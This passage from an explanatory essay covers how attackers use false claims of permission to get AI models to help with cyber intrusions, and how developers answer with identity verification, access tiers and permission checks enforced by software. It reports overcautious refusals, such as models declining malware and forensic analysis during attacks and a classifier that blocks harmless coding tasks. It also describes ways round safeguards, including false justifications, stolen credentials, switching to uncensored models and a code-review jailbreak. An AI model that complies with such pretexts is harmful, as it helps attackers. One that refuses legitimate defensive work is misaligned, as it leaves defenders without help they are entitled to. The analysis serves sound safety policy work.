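Neither investigation establishes how often a false claim works. If 90 of 100 successful attackers had claimed permission, their logs would look the same whether the claim had worked in 90 of 100 attempts or 90 of 10,000. Talos describes individual refusals but gives no overall rate. Anthropic confirmed few intrusions among the roughly 30 targets, but this measures how often the hacking worked, not how often Claude believed the operators.

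The Talos logs also overrepresent careless people, since careful attackers are less likely to leave their files exposed. Someone who gave up after one refusal would leave little to find. Nobody sent the same requests without the claims, so it is unclear whether some of the models would have complied anyway. The Wharton experiment included control prompts for this reason.

Talos couldn't always tell which users were malicious, even with long logs and other files from their computers. In the bug bounty and security-testing cases, it struggled to tell whether someone was working for a client or had invented the client to get past the model. This is good evidence for doubting that models can tell a false justification from a true one, because the investigators had more information than the models did and plenty of time to study it.

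Anthropic's records have a different gap, since they cover only Claude and only misuse that the company noticed. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, leaving out those with too little detail for a thorough assessment. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the analysis would miss an attacker whose story fooled both.

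### Checking the user outside the conversation

If the text can't show who the user is, a developer can check before the conversation starts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that verified professionals would then get fewer unnecessary refusals, and malicious users would find it harder to obtain dangerous help piece by piece.

OpenAI adopted this approach for cyber work in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user could be the code's owner or someone planning an attack, so OpenAI began using identity and other signs of trust to decide who gets more permissive treatment.

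In April, OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use them.

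Anthropic similarly blocks some dual-use cyber work by default and lets professionals apply for an exception. In October 2026, it replaced a single level of access with three, as set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
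| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids and other critical systems | Organisations only | 25 |

Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a security firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

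These checks would have made the espionage group's story harder to use, because the operators would have needed access to a real firm's account or a convincing firm of their own. A state-sponsored group might manage either, but either would take much more effort than typing a sentence.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish that they have permission for a particular job. A certified tester can still attack a company that never hired him. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is itself a claim. It is more credible than an anonymous claim because the organisation has given its legal name and can lose its access.

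How the developer withholds the capability from unverified users also matters. They can't send messages to GPT-5.4-Cyber, so they can't persuade it to help them. If verified and unverified users share a model and only the safeguards differ, an unverified user can still try to jailbreak it.

### Permissions that software enforces

When a model acts through other software, that software can check permissions itself. For example, someone using a hospital assistant with access to patient records might say that she is the nurse on duty and urgently needs a stranger's file. If the model decides whether to open it, a convincing story may be enough. The record system can instead check her login against the list of staff on the ward and, if she isn't on it, withhold the file from the model so the model can't disclose it.

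*AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a 2026 article from Convective, a consultancy that builds such systems, recommends this design in response to the Talos logs. It also recommends giving the model narrow permissions, such as read-only access to one customer's data, so that a persuaded model can do little damage.

This works only when the model has to fetch something or take an action. If the model can write an explanation from its own knowledge, no record system controls whether the user gets it. Permissions also don't help if the attacker sets them. Talos found that one French-speaking operator had approved 121 kinds of command in advance for his own assistant, which he was using to steal other people's passwords and keys. The victims needed permission checks on their own servers.

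### What verification costs

Verification requires users to give up some privacy. Besides asking for identity documents, Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Its original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements barred Anthropic from keeping their data, but the current programme makes exceptions for some of them. OpenAI warns that it may limit uses of its permissive models that it can't see. A security team handling a client's secrets may have good reasons to refuse these terms.

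Requiring a credential also disadvantages honest people who can't get one. In the example above, the 475 honest users without a credential are in the same group as nearly all the malicious users, so each one's apparent chance of being malicious rises from 5% to 9.4%. An independent researcher can't apply for Anthropic's higher tiers, however skilled she is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* recommends temporary manual approval for people who face structural barriers, which would help some of them but takes staff time.

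Delays can do damage in security work. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code refused to help a user analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. Cisco Talos reports that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which slowed the response. Verification might have prevented such refusals, but only if the defenders had applied for it in advance.

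Criminals can steal credentials, too. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study appeared to be using compromised company accounts and access tokens. If theft let 10% of malicious users present the credential in the example, instead of 1%, the chance that someone presenting it was malicious would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a key tied to a physical device since September 2026. This makes a stolen password much less useful but adds another requirement for honest users.

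Finally, an attacker can use a different model. When one model refused to help a Spanish-speaking operator find weaknesses in other people's apps, he switched to an uncensored one and made considerable progress. Nobody can require identification from a person running an open-weight model on his own computer. Verified access therefore protects only the capabilities that freely available models lack, and each new release can close that gap. Filtering the knowledge out of the training data, discussed earlier, is one of the few options that also covers open models.

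### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a model from everyone because it couldn't verify another fact about its users. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including foreign nationals it employed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The identity checks in its current cyber programme wouldn't always solve this problem, because they accept driving licences, which don't generally establish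 nationality.

Concern about a jailbreak appears to have prompted the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way past the safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. Hellard's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised broader concerns about frontier models with US officials, so this jailbreak may not have been the only reason.

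The method was hardly persuasion in the usual sense. Anthropic first described it as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The code's owner might make the same request, as in OpenAI's example. The request needs no false story because the user's right to the code is implied.

The two sides evidently disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its later account added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt new releases by every leading developer. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the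 government's letter contained no reasoning to compare with Anthropic's.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests as a safety margin. The new classifier widened that margin, so more programmers who wanted to fix their own code had their requests diverted to the older Opus 4.8.
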